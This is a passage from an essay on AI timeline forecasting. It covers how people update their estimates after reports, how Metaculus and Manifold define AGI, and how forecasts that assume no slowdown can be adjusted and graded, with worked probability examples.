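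One wrong input can spoil an otherwise good model. A comment under Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes a retrospective on Cotra's calculation from biological anchors. Cotra was close on how cheap computing power would become and how much companies would spend on it, but she assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition. According to the retrospective, the true figure was about 200%. Algorithms take 26 years to become a thousand times more efficient if they improve by 30% a year, but only a little over six if they improve by 200%.

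### Whether people update in only one direction

Tadepalli thinks people changed their estimates too much after METR's report and calls their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He mentions people who posted that the results made them feel physically ill. The same article lists evidence that points the other way, such as OpenAI's survey of its researchers and Google DeepMind's return to the front. His criticism would apply to anyone who changed their estimate a lot because of METR's report and ignored the other evidence.

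A big move in one direction isn't in itself a sign of bias. In the earlier example, the report has an 18.5% chance overall of appearing, and a reader at 30% should go up to 81% if it appears and down to 18% if it doesn't. These moves balance, because an 18.5% chance of going up by 51 points offsets an 81.5% chance of going down by about 12. Someone who updates properly may therefore make many small moves towards longer timelines and a few large ones towards shorter timelines. Jumping to 81% when the report appears but staying at 30% when it doesn't would be a sign of bias.

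In April, the AI Futures Project applied this reasoning to the views of AI company staff, some of whom expected automated research even sooner than the group did. The group gave these views a little weight because, if nobody at the companies had expected an AC by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

Mowshowitz had explained the November reaction differently four days before Tadepalli's article. He thought many people were "fixing their failure to update previously". The companies had been describing their internal progress for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. On his account, the sudden jumps were overdue, and the mistake was waiting for outsiders to confirm what the companies had said. He also thought some people were overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it was only a possibility.

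In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. The April post has the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This record answers the accusation that the group only ever shortens its timelines. It is a weaker answer to the charge that the group moved too far in November, because a forecaster can overreact in both directions.

The 2026 revisions also suggest the opposite fault, reacting too little. Kokotajlo's AC median moved earlier in April and again in August, and the SAR forecasts also moved earlier in November. If forecasters can predict which way their next revision will go, they should make it now. Three moves in the same direction could be chance, but repeatedly reacting too little would produce the same pattern. Forecasters can tell which it is by recording, before each major report comes out, what result would lengthen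 their timelines and by how much.

### What the forecasting sites count as AGI

Public forecasting sites combine many people's estimates, which reduces the influence of any one person's mistakes. But the questions they ask differ almost as much as the answers:

| Source | What has to happen | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus (late 2026) | One AI system passes a set of tests, including a two-hour Turing test | April 2030 |
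| Manifold | The same | 2036 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel (spring 2026) | AI beats top-10% experts at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | 2050 |
| State of AI Report (October 2026) | Not defined | 2027 |

The estimate with the most forecasters, about 1,900, comes from the Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which Barnett (2020) wrote. In October 2025 the estimate was October 2033, eight years away. In little over a year, the expected wait fell to less than three and a half years. On the same day in October 2025, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI, which is defined by a less strict set of tests, by August 2027, about six years earlier than the first general AI system.

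Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the Metaculus question, so the six-year difference between the two sites can't come from the definition. The Manifold question has had only 23 traders, which makes its estimate much less reliable. The estimate is also an average, and a small chance of a very late arrival makes an average much later. Someone who assigns a 60% chance to 2029, 30% to 2035 and 10% to 2090 has a median of 2029 but an average of about 2037.

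In the Turing test that both sites require, judges exchange text, images and audio with an AI for two hours and try to tell it from a person. This is an odd proxy for the milestones that matter in the rest of the debate, because a company could automate its research with an AI that nobody had trained to pass for human. An AI could also pass every test and still fall short of Newman's definition of AGI because it cost more than the workers it might replace. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, traders gave a 76% chance that the person who asked would not be comfortable calling the winning system AGI, but there were only seven traders, so this is weak evidence.

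Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, makes the comparison with the State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich. Unusually, the review grades its own predictions. Of its ten predictions from the year before, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. Under its rules, a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. But its last prediction for the coming year is "AGI 2027", which nobody will be able to grade fairly without a definition. The panel's forecast of 2050 has a clear definition, but it dates from April and May 2026, before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report.

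Combining many people's answers doesn't make them consistent. *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, an older Metaculus essay, found that Metaculus users expected AGI in 2042 by a low standard and 2057 by a higher one. But they also expected superintelligence, which is harder than either, within about 7 to 14 months of AGI by the low standard. The essay compares this to predicting a person on Mars before a person in the stratosphere. Different people may have answered each question. Someone who read only the takeoff questions would have concluded that takeoff would be fast, even though the 15-year gap between the two AGI dates suggested a slow one.

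### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project and Metaculus also forecast different things. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast when milestones would arrive if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier forecasts were ambiguous, because its supplementary notes implied an allowance for slowdowns while some of the forecasters assumed there wouldn't be any. Metaculus users forecast when an AI will pass the tests, so they have to allow for regulation, war and a collapse in funding.

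To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to adjust a forecast that assumes no slowdown for the chance that one occurs. Suppose SAR has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down. If the reader thinks a serious slowdown is 30% likely and would reduce that chance to 20%, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%.

Two forecasters can therefore agree about the technology and still publish different numbers. Valentine (2026), in *Cold Takes*, gives about a 20% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive by the end of 2027, and cites Christiano's figure of 30%. The AI Futures Project gives 35–65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Valentine's figure would match the bottom of that range if Valentine assumed a 43% chance of a slowdown that delayed TED-AI past 2027.

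The condition also affects what a reader can conclude from a missed date. Suppose nobody slows development and 2027 ends without TED-AI. A forecaster who put 65% on TED-AI by then gave this outcome a 35% chance, and one who put 20% on it gave this outcome an 80% chance. The second chance is about 2.3 times the first, so a reader who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now give the second about 70% of their trust. Valentine is right that a miss wouldn't discredit everyone who took the possibility seriously. But if companies or governments do slow development, a miss would not test a forecast that was conditional on no slowdown.

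This gives forecasters an easy excuse unless they say beforehand what counts as a slowdown. The group wants a slowdown, and its November post called for an industry-wide pause. A six-month halt in training at every leading company should clearly excuse a missed SAR date, but a pause in releases alone shouldn't, since research can continue. In intermediate cases, such as one company delaying one training run by a few weeks, a fair rule would be to extend the deadline by only the length of the delay.
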